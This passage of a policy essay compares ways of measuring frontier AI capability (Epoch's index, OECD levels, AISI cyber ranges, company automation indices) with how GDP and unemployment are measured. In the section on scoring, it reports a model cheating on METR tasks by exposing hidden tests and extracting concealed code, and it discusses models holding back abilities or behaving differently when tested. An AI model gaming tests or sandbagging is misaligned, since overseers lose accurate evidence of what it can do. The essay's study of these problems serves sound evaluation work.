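The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model one score based on many benchmarks. Nobody has to time any people, and a model need not have taken every test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty:

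**score = σ(slope × (ability − difficulty))**

Here σ is the logistic function, the same S-shaped curve as in METR's method. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73 per cent, and one two units above scores 88 per cent. The slope is high when a benchmark's questions are all about equally hard, because a small gain in ability then moves a model from failing most of them to passing most of them.

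To see how this joins different tests, suppose an old model took only an easy test, a new model took only a hard one, and a third model, released between them, took both. Let both slopes be 1 and the difficulty of the easy test be 0.

- The old model scores 50 per cent on the easy test, so its ability is 0.
- The middle model scores 73 per cent on the easy test, so its ability is 1.
- The middle model scores 27 per cent on the hard test, which must therefore be one unit above its ability. The difficulty of the hard test is 2.
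- The new model scores 50 per cent on the hard test, so its ability is 2.

The new model is two units ahead of the old one, although they were never tested on the same benchmark. When a product disappears from shops, price statisticians similarly link its price series to a replacement's, using a period when both were on sale. Ho and colleagues estimated the model abilities and the benchmark difficulties and slopes that best fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They excluded models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks because those would do little to link the benchmarks.

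The scores alone do not determine the scale. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged, because the gaps between abilities and difficulties would stay the same. Doubling all the abilities and difficulties while halving the slopes would also leave the predicted scores unchanged. Researchers therefore have to fix two values, like the freezing and boiling points of water on the Celsius scale. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the published index, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* instead set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, at its medium setting, at 150.

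Only the gaps between scores on Epoch AI's index have meaning, because the 130 and 150 that set its scale are arbitrary. A model at 150 is therefore not 15 per cent more capable than one at 130. Epoch AI's September 2026 page on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gives that model 167, which is 17 points ahead of GPT-5. The gap between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is slightly larger. According to Epoch AI, the index now draws on 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI also publishes separate scores for software engineering and mathematics.

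An official can make an index score more concrete by relating it to benchmark scores or to METR's horizons. Epoch AI plots the score that a model at any given point on the index would be expected to get on each benchmark. Ho and colleagues found that their ability scores predicted the logarithm of METR's horizons fairly well (an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit). Under their conversion, each rise of 0.55 units, about a year's progress at the frontier in their data, multiplied the horizon by 7.6. The two series can therefore describe the same progress even though, on an ordinary chart, the index climbs in a fairly straight line and METR's horizons rise ever more steeply.

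The method assumes that one number can represent a model's ability, which Ho and colleagues admit is false. Claude models, for example, did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that tests geography from images. The method is also weak on the newest benchmarks. When nearly every model fails a test, the results give little evidence of how hard it is, and the fit tends to overestimate its difficulty.

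The ECI seems best suited to broad questions, such as whether frontier progress is speeding up or how far one country's models trail another's. To monitor a particular danger, such as models helping with hacking, a government would want a test of that danger.

### Experts assign a level

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, compares AI with people through its AI Capability Indicators. The approach is similar to the one it uses to compare the skills of schoolchildren and adults across countries. CADE's *OECD releases framework to evaluate AI capabilities against human skills* lists nine domains, including language, problem solving, creativity, social interaction, vision and robotic intelligence. Each domain has a five-level scale, from tasks that researchers widely regard as solved (level 1) to performance equivalent to that of humans in real-world conditions (level 5).

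Experts assign the levels by judgement, not by applying a formula to test results. According to the OECD, 30 AI researchers, psychologists, labour economists and assessment specialists linked benchmark results to human abilities, and 25 other researchers reviewed the scales. The experts can consider things that no benchmark covers well, such as whether a robot copes with an untidy kitchen, but readers have to trust that a second group would have reached the same level. Levels also cannot be equated across scales, so level 3 in vision does not represent the same amount of capability as level 3 in language.

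The first ratings cover the systems available in November 2024 and place AI at level 2 or 3 in every domain. The experts deferred to the next edition the then-new "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The OECD planned to release a first full version once it had feedback and a systematic procedure for updates.

At this pace, the indicators would be of little use for spotting a sudden change. They would help an education minister planning a curriculum for the next decade see which human abilities AI still lacks. The OECD has since compared AI's capabilities with what particular jobs require. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* reports that the gap was smallest in office and administrative support, and larger in jobs that depend on judgement, social interaction or varied physical work. The OECD stressed that the comparison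 measures exposure to AI and does not predict job losses.

### Britain's cyber tests

AISI has the most developed government series, which focuses on the danger of hacking. Its testers give models tasks at several skill levels and estimate how long each would take a human expert. In its December 2025 report on frontier trends, AISI found that models could complete about half of the apprentice-level tasks, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. It estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months. Models tested in the spring of 2026 exceeded that trend.

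Tests of separate tasks may not capture the difficulty of a real attack, in which the intruder has to find a way in, steal passwords, move between machines and recover from mistakes. AISI therefore built simulated company networks. One simulated attack has 32 steps, from the first look around the network to full control, and AISI estimated that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with about 16 for the next best model.

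Counting steps is useful because it shows progress in models that never finish. A test that recorded only complete takeovers would have shown zeros until the first success, giving no earlier warning. The simulated network had no defenders trying to remove the attacker, so 3 in 10 is not the chance of breaking into a well-defended bank. An official could use the series to decide how urgently hospitals and power companies need to fix old software, a more immediate question than most of the other measures can help answer.

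### Companies measure themselves

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI research and development its model, Claude, already does, without using test questions. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic drew on Slack messages and other internal records and rated the work on a scale developed by Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises.

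In August 2026 Claude was at AL4 for 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI R&D work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It was at AL3 or above for more than 90 per cent of the work and at AL5 for none. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. It told Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, that other developers could reproduce the index and third parties could validate it. This would be valuable because Anthropic currently supplies the model being rated, the records and the models that do the rating.

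The index is meant to warn of recursive self-improvement, but it measures the share of work Claude leads, not the speed of progress. Claude could lead a quarter of the tasks without progress speeding up, if the slowest tasks still needed people.

METR separately estimated how fast Anthropic was improving its models, after working with the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it concluded that progress on well-defined tasks was nearly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed around 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but called that figure very uncertain too. METR gave little weight to informal Slack polls in which staff guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. Anthropic removed from the published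 report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to take much of the report on trust.

OpenAI uses a measure closer to METR's horizon, but applies it to its researchers' real tasks. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate on tasks needing two to four hours of human work rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13 to 35 per cent. The agents did much better at monitoring training runs (79 per cent) than at writing the code that serves finished models to users (25 per cent).

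On these figures, the 50 per cent point for real research at OpenAI would be around two or three hours, far below METR's 16 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes this as evidence that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI does at work. However, the two figures involve different tasks, models and definitions of success.

Neither company has to keep publishing. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that evidence on this subject depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests that fuller data could cover the share of research spending that goes on capital, whether automation speeds up capabilities work more than safety work, and whether people's ability to oversee the research keeps pace.

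### What goes in, and what people use

Training compute is the oldest input measure and the one lawmakers have put into statutes. A common rule of thumb estimates it by multiplying a model's parameters (its weights) by the number of tokens, or word fragments, in its training data, and then by six. A model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens would need about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold and below California's. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, analysts count only the parameters used. The rule leaves out later training by trial and error, which is a growing part of the total.

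When developers don't disclose how much computation they used to train a model, Epoch AI estimates it. It put xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Such figures mainly show governments which companies can build a frontier model.

Spending is an earlier indicator than compute, because companies order chips and buildings long before they use them to train models. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta invested roughly $400 billion in capital projects in 2025, though the total includes warehouses and ordinary cloud services. Spending inside the laboratories is more specific to AI. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October 2026, 62 per cent more than in September. That increase may come from better agents or just from larger budgets.

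Some measures track how widely AI is used instead of what it can do. In the US Census Bureau's business survey, about 18 per cent of firms said they used AI in late 2025, soon after the bureau widened its question. This is the closest AI measure to an ordinary official statistic, and labour ministries can use it to decide where to look for effects on jobs. But a firm counts as a user whether one employee drafts emails with a chatbot or the whole accounts department relies on AI.

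Company records can also show what people use AI for. The Anthropic Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026) sorts conversations with Claude by task and occupation while protecting users' privacy. Anthropic found that Claude succeeds less often on tasks that would take a person longer, the same pattern that METR found in its tests. However, the index covers only one company's customers.

The last measure is the price of a fixed capability. An analyst chooses a benchmark score and each year records the price of the cheapest model that reaches it. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* did this for GPT-3.5's score on a test of general knowledge. The price per million tokens fell from $20 in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, a factor of more than 280. Frontier measures do not capture falling prices like these. If officials are worried about a model that most criminals cannot afford to run, a price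 series would help them estimate how long that will remain true.

| Series | Recent value | What a policymaker could use it for |
|---|---|---|
| METR time horizon | At least 16 hours at 50% success (Claude Mythos Preview, May 2026) | Seeing how fast AI moves from chores to projects |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 167 (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | Comparing models and spotting a general acceleration |
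| OECD AI Capability Indicators | Level 2 or 3 of 5 in every domain (November 2024) | Planning education and skills |
| AISI simulated network attack | Complete in 3 of 10 attempts (Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026) | Deciding how urgently to strengthen defences |
| Anthropic R&D Automation Index | Claude leads 26% of the work (August 2026) | Early warning of AI that builds AI |
| OpenAI research tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 46% success (October 2026) | Checking test results against real work |
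| Training compute | About 5 × 10²⁶ operations (Grok 4, July 2025, estimate) | Deciding which developers to regulate |
| Capital investment by four large companies | About $400 billion (2025) | Anticipating future models |
| US firms using AI | About 18% (late 2025) | Finding where jobs may change |
| Price of GPT-3.5-level answers | $0.07 per million tokens (October 2024) | Judging how soon a capability becomes cheap |

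## Why does AI have no equivalent of GDP or the unemployment rate?

A government can look up the unemployment rate to see whether joblessness has risen, but for AI capability there are at least ten series, which use different units and sometimes rank the same models differently. Making one of them official by law would not make its values comparable from year to year. Economic statistics are comparable over time because agencies define what they count, sample it from a known list and publish the method. When they change the method, they run the old and new versions side by side. They also revise on a timetable and keep people with a stake in the result away from the calculation.

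### How the unemployment rate stays comparable

An American counts as unemployed if she has no job, could start one and has looked for one in the past four weeks. People waiting for recall from a temporary layoff also count, but someone who gave up searching two months ago does not. Economists argue about what the definition should be, but it stays the same from month to month.

The U.S. unemployment rate comes from a household survey that began in 1940 and now covers about 60,000 eligible households, or roughly 110,000 people, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The Census Bureau selects the households from a list of addresses called the sampling frame. Every address has a known probability of selection, so statisticians can calculate how much the result might vary by chance. A monthly change of less than about 0.2 percentage points is usually too small to distinguish from sampling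 error.

Each household answers for four months, drops out for eight and returns for four, so about three-quarters of the sample carries over from one month to the next. Before the agencies computerised the interviews and rewrote the questions in 1994, they also spent about 18 months testing the new questionnaire on a separate sample of 12,000 households while the old survey continued. The comparison suggested that the new questions would raise the measured unemployment rate by about half a percentage point, though later analysis put the effect much closer to zero. The overlap was imperfect, but it gave users an idea of how large the break in the series might be.

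Anyone can look up how the US unemployment rate is measured. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' manual, *Current Population Survey*, covers concepts, design, calculation and history. The bureau revises its seasonal adjustments every year on a known date. Its staff have no stake in the result, which is partly why the dismissal of their commissioner in 2025 caused such alarm.

### How GDP copes with new products

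Measuring GDP is more like measuring AI, because the things being counted keep changing. Suppose an economy makes only bread and computers. In the first year it produces 100 loaves at $2 and 10 computers at $20, for a total of $400. In the second year it produces 100 loaves at $2 and 20 computers at $10, again for a total of $400. Output has grown, but the growth rate depends on which year's prices the statistician uses.

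- At first-year prices, output rises from $400 to $600, or by 50 per cent.
- At second-year prices, it rises from $300 to $400, or by 33 per cent.
- The Fisher index takes the geometric mean of the two ratios, √(1.5 × 1.333), which is 1.41. Output has grown by 41 per cent.

For the third year, the statistician repeats the calculation with the prices of the second and third years, then multiplies the results together. The Bureau of Economic Analysis calls this a chain-type index because it links consecutive periods. According to the Federal Reserve economist Whelan, the American accounts adopted it in 1996. Before then, statisticians valued every year's output at the prices of a single base year, so they would have kept valuing computers at $20 long after they had become cheap.

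Chaining lets a series run from typewriters to laptops without comparing the two directly, as long as enough of the same products are on sale in each pair of neighbouring years. The drawback, explained in the IMF's guidance, is that chained totals do not equal the sum of their parts. The American manual, the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *NIPA Handbook*, describes itself as a "living reference" that changes with the methods. The bureau publishes three estimates for each quarter, a month apart, and revises the accounts again every year.

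### The official figures have flaws too

Chaining accounts for changes in prices and quantities but not in quality, and a computer bought in 1996 was better than one bought in 1990. If part of a price rise paid for a faster processor, a statistician who counts the whole rise as inflation overstates inflation and understates growth. In 1996 a commission under the economist Michael Boskin told the Senate Finance Committee that the Consumer Price Index overstated inflation by about 1.1 percentage points a year. It attributed 0.6 points of that to new products and better quality. Over 20 years, an error of 1.1 points a year would make prices look about 24 per cent higher than they were.

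The commission had to estimate much of the quality effect by judgement, and some economists thought its figure was too high. The statistical agencies have since improved their methods, but nobody has a fully satisfactory way to price a product that did not exist last year. The Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Estimating Methods* (2023) still has a section on adjusting for quality change.

In April 2020, interviewers for the US unemployment survey wrongly recorded many people sent home by the pandemic as employed but absent from work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published a rate of 14.7 per cent and explained that the true figure might be almost 5 points higher. The episode worsened existing confusion about how the rate works, according to the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19*. The share of households answering the survey has also fallen, from about 90 per cent in the early 2010s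 to under 70 per cent by 2025.

These are serious errors in numbers that move markets. But outsiders could find them and estimate their size because the agencies had written down what they were trying to measure.

### Nobody has a list of tasks

There is no list of all the tasks people might give to an AI, showing how common or important each one is, that could be sampled like a list of American addresses. In a January account of the time horizon's limitations, one of its main creators conceded that the range of tasks behind it is not very well defined (METR, 2026). METR mostly builds tasks that models cannot do yet but may manage within a year or two. That is a sensible way to design a test, but it does not produce a representative sample of anybody's work.

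Time horizons depend heavily on the choice of tasks. When METR applied its method to other fields, horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. METR's author puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen at about two minutes. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that the price of a job did not predict whether a model could do it. Price should roughly reflect how long a job takes a person, so this result is a problem for any measure based on human time. METR's author says he cannot explain it.

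Even within software, a few tasks can move the headline figure. METR (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to test how much its results depend on choices in the analysis. On the full set of about 230 tasks, the model had a time horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes. Leaving out the 34 tasks that anyone can read online cut this to 7 hours and 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are probably genuine. METR also thinks that the selection of tasks matters more than any choice of formula, and that it often leaves the true value uncertain by a factor of two in either direction.

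The formula can also give a model a lower score for strictly better results, which a minister would find hard to explain. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The improved results produced a steeper fitted curve, which crosses the 50 per cent line sooner.

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a very small, biased sample of people. The second objection is stronger for long tasks, because METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January 2026 set and estimated the rest. METR calculates that four-fifths of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. This wide margin affects results for the recent models that policymakers care about most, but it affects the long-run trend much less.

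### Tests with wrong answers

A benchmark stops measuring progress once models approach full marks, whereas an unemployment survey still works when unemployment falls to 3 per cent. Errors in a benchmark may also become apparent only when models score that highly.

FrontierMath is a set of very hard, mostly secret mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and checked. In January 2026 its publisher, Epoch AI, corrected two problems in the hardest group, Tier 4, and adjusted several models' scores, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. In May, a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people had finished checking, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12 in June, a total of 42 per cent of the original 350, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

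Such errors limit the score a model can get by answering correctly. If a third of the answer key is wrong, a perfect model gets about 67 per cent, and an observer may conclude that progress has stalled. Correcting the key then produces a jump in scores that looks like a breakthrough. Epoch AI avoided the worst of this confusion by keeping the old version available and labelling the new one.

SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of programming, had a similar problem. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that it had audited 138 problems that models often failed, and that at least 59.4 per cent of them had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. These checks lower scores. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training, which raises scores. Analysts cannot correct scores for the combined effect of the two faults.

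Measuring whether a model is highly reliable requires a test with very few errors, as an example from a METR author shows. Suppose a test measures the length of task that a model completes 99 per cent of the time, known as its 99 per cent horizon. If 2 per cent of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98 per cent, and every model's 99 per cent horizon would come out as zero. He estimates that the measurement would need around 300 highly varied tasks in each band of length.

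### Why a worn-out test is hard to link

Evaluators could replace an old test and link the new one to it through models tested on both, much as statisticians link old and new GDP series. This works only if the old test can still measure those models.

Take a test of 100 equally difficult questions, with the slope of the curve from ability to score set at 1. If a model answers a share p correctly, its estimated ability relative to the test's difficulty is the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). The standard error, the usual measure of how far chance might throw the estimate off, is:

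**standard error = 1 ÷ √(100 × p × (1 − p))**

This is 1 ÷ √25, or 0.20, at a score of 50 per cent, and 1 ÷ √1.96, or 0.71, at 98 per cent.

| Score | Standard error of ability | Effect of one more right answer | Questions needed for an error of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.04 | 100 |
| 80% | 0.25 | 0.06 | 156 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 0.12 | 278 |
| 98% | 0.71 | 0.70 | 1,276 |

The third column shows the reason. One lucky guess barely changes the estimate near the middle of the scale, but moves it by 0.70 at 98 per cent. At 100 per cent the formula gives an infinite estimate of ability, because the test can no longer measure how far the model exceeds the level the questions require.

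If the model that scored 98 per cent on the old test scores 50 per cent on a new one of the same length, the new test is harder by ln(0.98 ÷ 0.02), or 3.9 units. The errors from the two tests combine to √(0.71² + 0.20²), or about 0.74, so the true gap could plausibly be between 2.4 and 5.3 units. Any comparison between new and old results includes that uncertainty. If testers had linked the tests earlier, through a weaker model halfway between them that scored about 88 per cent on the old one and 12 per cent on the new one, the combined error would have been only a little over 0.4. Using several linking models would reduce the error that comes from luck on particular attempts, but their results would all depend on the same few remaining hard questions.

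Mathematics benchmarks now have almost the same problem. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the corrected Tier 4, missing one of the 41 private problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) offers a successor of 68 conjectures that were unsolved in August 2026, with a budget of $300 for each attempt. Astra solved two of them, or 3 per cent. By the same formula, with the same simplifying assumptions, the new set is about 7.2 units harder than the old one, with a standard error of about 1.2. This estimate also assumes that finding a known answer and proving an open conjecture draw on the same ability.

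Test designers therefore need to introduce the replacement while the old test still separates the best models, and they may have only months to do so. METR released its enlarged set of tasks on 29 January 2026 and called it nearly saturated in its progress report for February (METR, 2026).

### Two scores on the same day

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of unfamiliar puzzle games that models must learn to play without instructions. GPT-6 Astra had two scores on the day it launched, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* attributes the difference to the harness. The standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, let Astra carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The other used OpenAI's own features, which kept the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed the record when a game ran long.

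| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With OpenAI's features, Astra did better with no extra reasoning than it did at maximum effort in the standard harness, and at less cost.

OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the model lost its private reasoning after every move, and also lost its oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. Turning on two settings from the company's products raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI argues that tests should match the way customers use a model.

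ARC Prize wants to compare companies like for like, and it thinks a truly general system should cope with the plain setup. Its position and OpenAI's are both reasonable. A buyer would want OpenAI's figure, as would an official worried about misuse, since criminals will use the best harness they can find. Someone tracking progress across companies needs the standard figure.

Comparisons are misleading when they mix scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that many reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the standard harness. The fair comparison, 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, still shows a large improvement. ARC Prize now publishes both results with labels. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also publishes several measures of unemployment, six in all, but it names one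 as the official rate.

Changing the harness sometimes has a smaller effect. When METR switched to different testing software, it ran five models on the same tasks under both systems. GPT-4o and o3 did somewhat worse under the new system, while the two newest models showed no significant difference.

### Eleven hours, 71 hours or 270

In June METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its usual harness. In some tasks the model put code in its early submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another it extracted concealed source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated the 50 per cent horizon three ways.

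- Counting the cheating as failure, METR's standard rule, gives about 11.3 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- Throwing out the attempts that involved cheating gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then have no data.
- Counting the cheating as success gives more than 270 hours.

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores and the general trend to judge that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

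A manual can settle part of how to score cheating, just as the unemployment survey settles what counts as looking for work. METR already has a rule that counts cheating as failure, but it depends on catching the cheating, and a model that cheats undetected gets a higher score. The rule also fits poorly when a task resembles a real attack on a computer system, where exploiting a bug that the designers overlooked is hardly a failure.

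### How fast is the horizon doubling?

METR's supporters are largely right to answer most complaints about single values by pointing to the trend, but published estimates of the trend differ. Kwa and colleagues first put the doubling time at 207 days, and later estimates go as low as 89 days.

| Tasks | Models released since | Doubling time | Growth in a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original set, first paper | 2019 | 207 days | 3.4 times |
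| Original set, more models | 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Original set | 2023 | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| Enlarged set | 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Original set | 2024 | 109 days | 10 times |
| Enlarged set | 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

Starting from a horizon of 16 hours, an official could honestly project a horizon one year later of about 54 hours (a little over one working week) using the slowest rate, or about 275 hours (nearly seven working weeks) using the fastest.

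Part of the spread comes from measuring different periods, so the results don't necessarily conflict. With the original tasks, changing only the start date to 2024 shortens the doubling time from 196 to 109 days, as one would expect if progress sped up. GDP growth over ten years also differs from growth over the past year, but statistical agencies have widely recognised standard periods.

The rest comes from changes to the tasks. METR added 73, removed 15 and updated 53. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 then fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and attributes this to the lack of rigid criteria for choosing them. It re-tested only some of the older models, so the two trends are based on slightly different sets of models.

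All of these values also predate METR's March 2026 correction, which METR says lowered recent horizons by up to 20 per cent and older ones by less, so the latest doubling times are probably a little too short. Kwa and colleagues got a doubling time of about 70 days from a different benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, and suspected that its estimates of human working time caused the difference.

METR's series has no fixed timetable either. METR warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models, because it has limited staff and may skip a release. In the summer of 2026, its list of models without a time-horizon estimate included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. This is fair for a small nonprofit, but a finance ministry would not accept an unemployment series that left out some large states because there were too few interviewers.

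### When developers aim at the test

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to lose its value once people use it as a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart was writing in 1975 about attempts to control the money supply, but the law also applies to unemployment figures. In the 1980s the British government changed the rules on benefits and on counting claimants about 30 times, nearly always in ways that lowered the total. Statisticians eventually gave more prominence to a household survey, whose total ministers could not lower by changing who qualified for benefits.

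AI developers have a more direct way to do this. If a computer can mark a task, a company can usually train a model on many similar tasks, rewarding correct answers. Even if nobody cheats or looks at the benchmark, the model becomes very good at work that resembles tests, so its scores overstate how well it does other work. METR's author says that to avoid this completely, he would have to build exercises more realistic than those the laboratories build for training, which is hard.

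Secret questions help, but somebody has to pay for them, and in FrontierMath's case it was OpenAI. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI could see all 290 problems then in the first three tiers, with solutions to 237, and 28 of the 48 problems in Tier 4. Epoch AI deliberately withheld the rest, because without a held-out set it could not have checked for an unfair advantage. In the first three tiers, where it withheld only solutions, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 42 per cent of the held-out set and 52 per cent of the rest. In Tier 4, where it also withheld problems, the model solved 55 per cent of the held-out set and 25 per cent of the rest. The gaps point in opposite directions, so they give no sign that access helped.

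Testers can also depend on a developer for access. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result, and that it understood the review to be about confidential information. It also says OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public material, so nobody should treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

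Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. A model might hold back an ability that would lead its developer to restrict it, or follow rules in a test that it would break elsewhere. People react to surveys too. Americans, for example, are more likely to report being unemployed in their first interview than in later ones, but this pattern appears every month and statisticians can measure it. A model's test result alone may not reveal that the model behaved differently because it was being tested.

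After seeing GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment, METR concluded that if later models misbehave much less, they may be safer, or they may have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI reports a drop of this kind on a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when facing a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48 per cent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. To know which explanation is right, an outsider would need to see how Astra behaves in ordinary use.

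### What an average leaves out

Even a perfect general index would be poor at warning of a jump in one dangerous ability. Suppose it were the plain average of 40 benchmarks, one of them on hacking. If a new model raised the hacking score from 10 to 90 per cent and changed nothing else, the index would rise by two points.

The Epoch Capabilities Index is more sophisticated than an average, but it can also hide differences. Epoch AI's *AI in math* puts GPT-6 Astra at 166 in mid-September, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. An official who used the general index to decide which model's coding abilities to examine first would pick the model with the lower software engineering score.

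Rare successes are even harder to measure. If an attack works once in 1,000 attempts, a tester who tries it eight times has less than a 1 per cent chance of seeing it succeed, while a criminal who tries it 1,000 times has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A 50 per cent success rate is therefore the wrong standard for some of the worst dangers.

American GDP was still growing in 2007, while banks were becoming dangerously fragile. After the financial crisis that followed, governments collected separate data on financial risk rather than trying to build the risk of a banking crisis into GDP.

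### GDP is a convention as well

A defender of AI measurement could fairly object that this holds a young field to the standard of a mature one. National income had to be defined, too. Kuznets and his successors decided to leave out housework, and governments took decades to agree on much else. The United States used gross national product as its main measure until 1991, and it did not count companies' research spending as investment until 2013. Kuznets's first tables also had errors, and the time-horizon measure was barely a year and a half old in the autumn of 2026.

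Much of this objection is right. A definition of cheating, a standard harness, a release calendar and a rule for choosing tasks are all conventions, and a competent body could settle them without a scientific breakthrough. An arbitrary rule would work if the body kept to it and published the alternatives alongside. The three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol would have been less confusing in a series that always reported all three.

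The comparison with GDP is weaker in other respects. Statisticians can use market prices to weigh computers against loaves of bread, even if the result is imperfect. There is no market price for weighing progress in law against progress in chemistry, and the SWE-Lancer result suggests that wages may not provide the weights.

AI also changes faster than the economy. METR's horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, a factor of about 29,000, while inflation-adjusted American output grew by less than a fifth. A price statistician who falls behind on computers mismeasures one part of the economy, but most of the goods in last year's basket are still on sale. An AI tester may have to replace nearly all the useful questions within a year, while the companies being tested train on similar material.

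## How should a small AI council be built and used?

If no single number can describe frontier AI, someone has to interpret several imperfect ones and tell the government what they mean together. A small council of full-time experts could do this if it had access to unpublished evidence and an official were required to respond to the council. In the United States, the council's design now depends heavily on a June 2026 Supreme Court ruling that lets the President dismiss most officials who hold power over private companies.

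### Who has proposed one?

There seems to be no prominent proposal for an AI council modelled on the Council of Economic Advisers, though a little-known paper or forum post may contain one. Under that model, a few experts would help write a yearly report that a committee of Congress must study. The better-known proposals each include only part of this.

*A President's Council on Artificial Intelligence*, published in The New Atlantis, uses as its precedent the bioethics council that President George W. Bush created by executive order in 2001. Its members deliberated in public about the ethics of new technologies, which is a different job from measuring them. The council's history also gives reason for caution. In 2004 the White House dropped Elizabeth Blackburn, a cell biologist who had disagreed with the council's reports on stem cells, though officials denied that this was the reason. President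 Obama disbanded the council in 2009.

Brookings' *Why we need a new agency to regulate advanced artificial intelligence* proposes an "AI Control Council", but that council would be a regulator. A Federation of American Scientists plan would provide access to the President more like the economic council's. It would have an enlarged CAISI give emergency assessments directly to the President and the National Security Council, according to Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order* (2026).

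Senators Mark Warner and Mike Rounds want a commission on AI and work. Under their bill, described in FedScoop's *Warner, Rounds float federal commission to guide AI policymaking*, ten members of Congress would choose the commission's other members. The commission would report after seven months and deliver its final recommendations after 13. Because it would be ad hoc, nobody would have to repeat its work in the third year.

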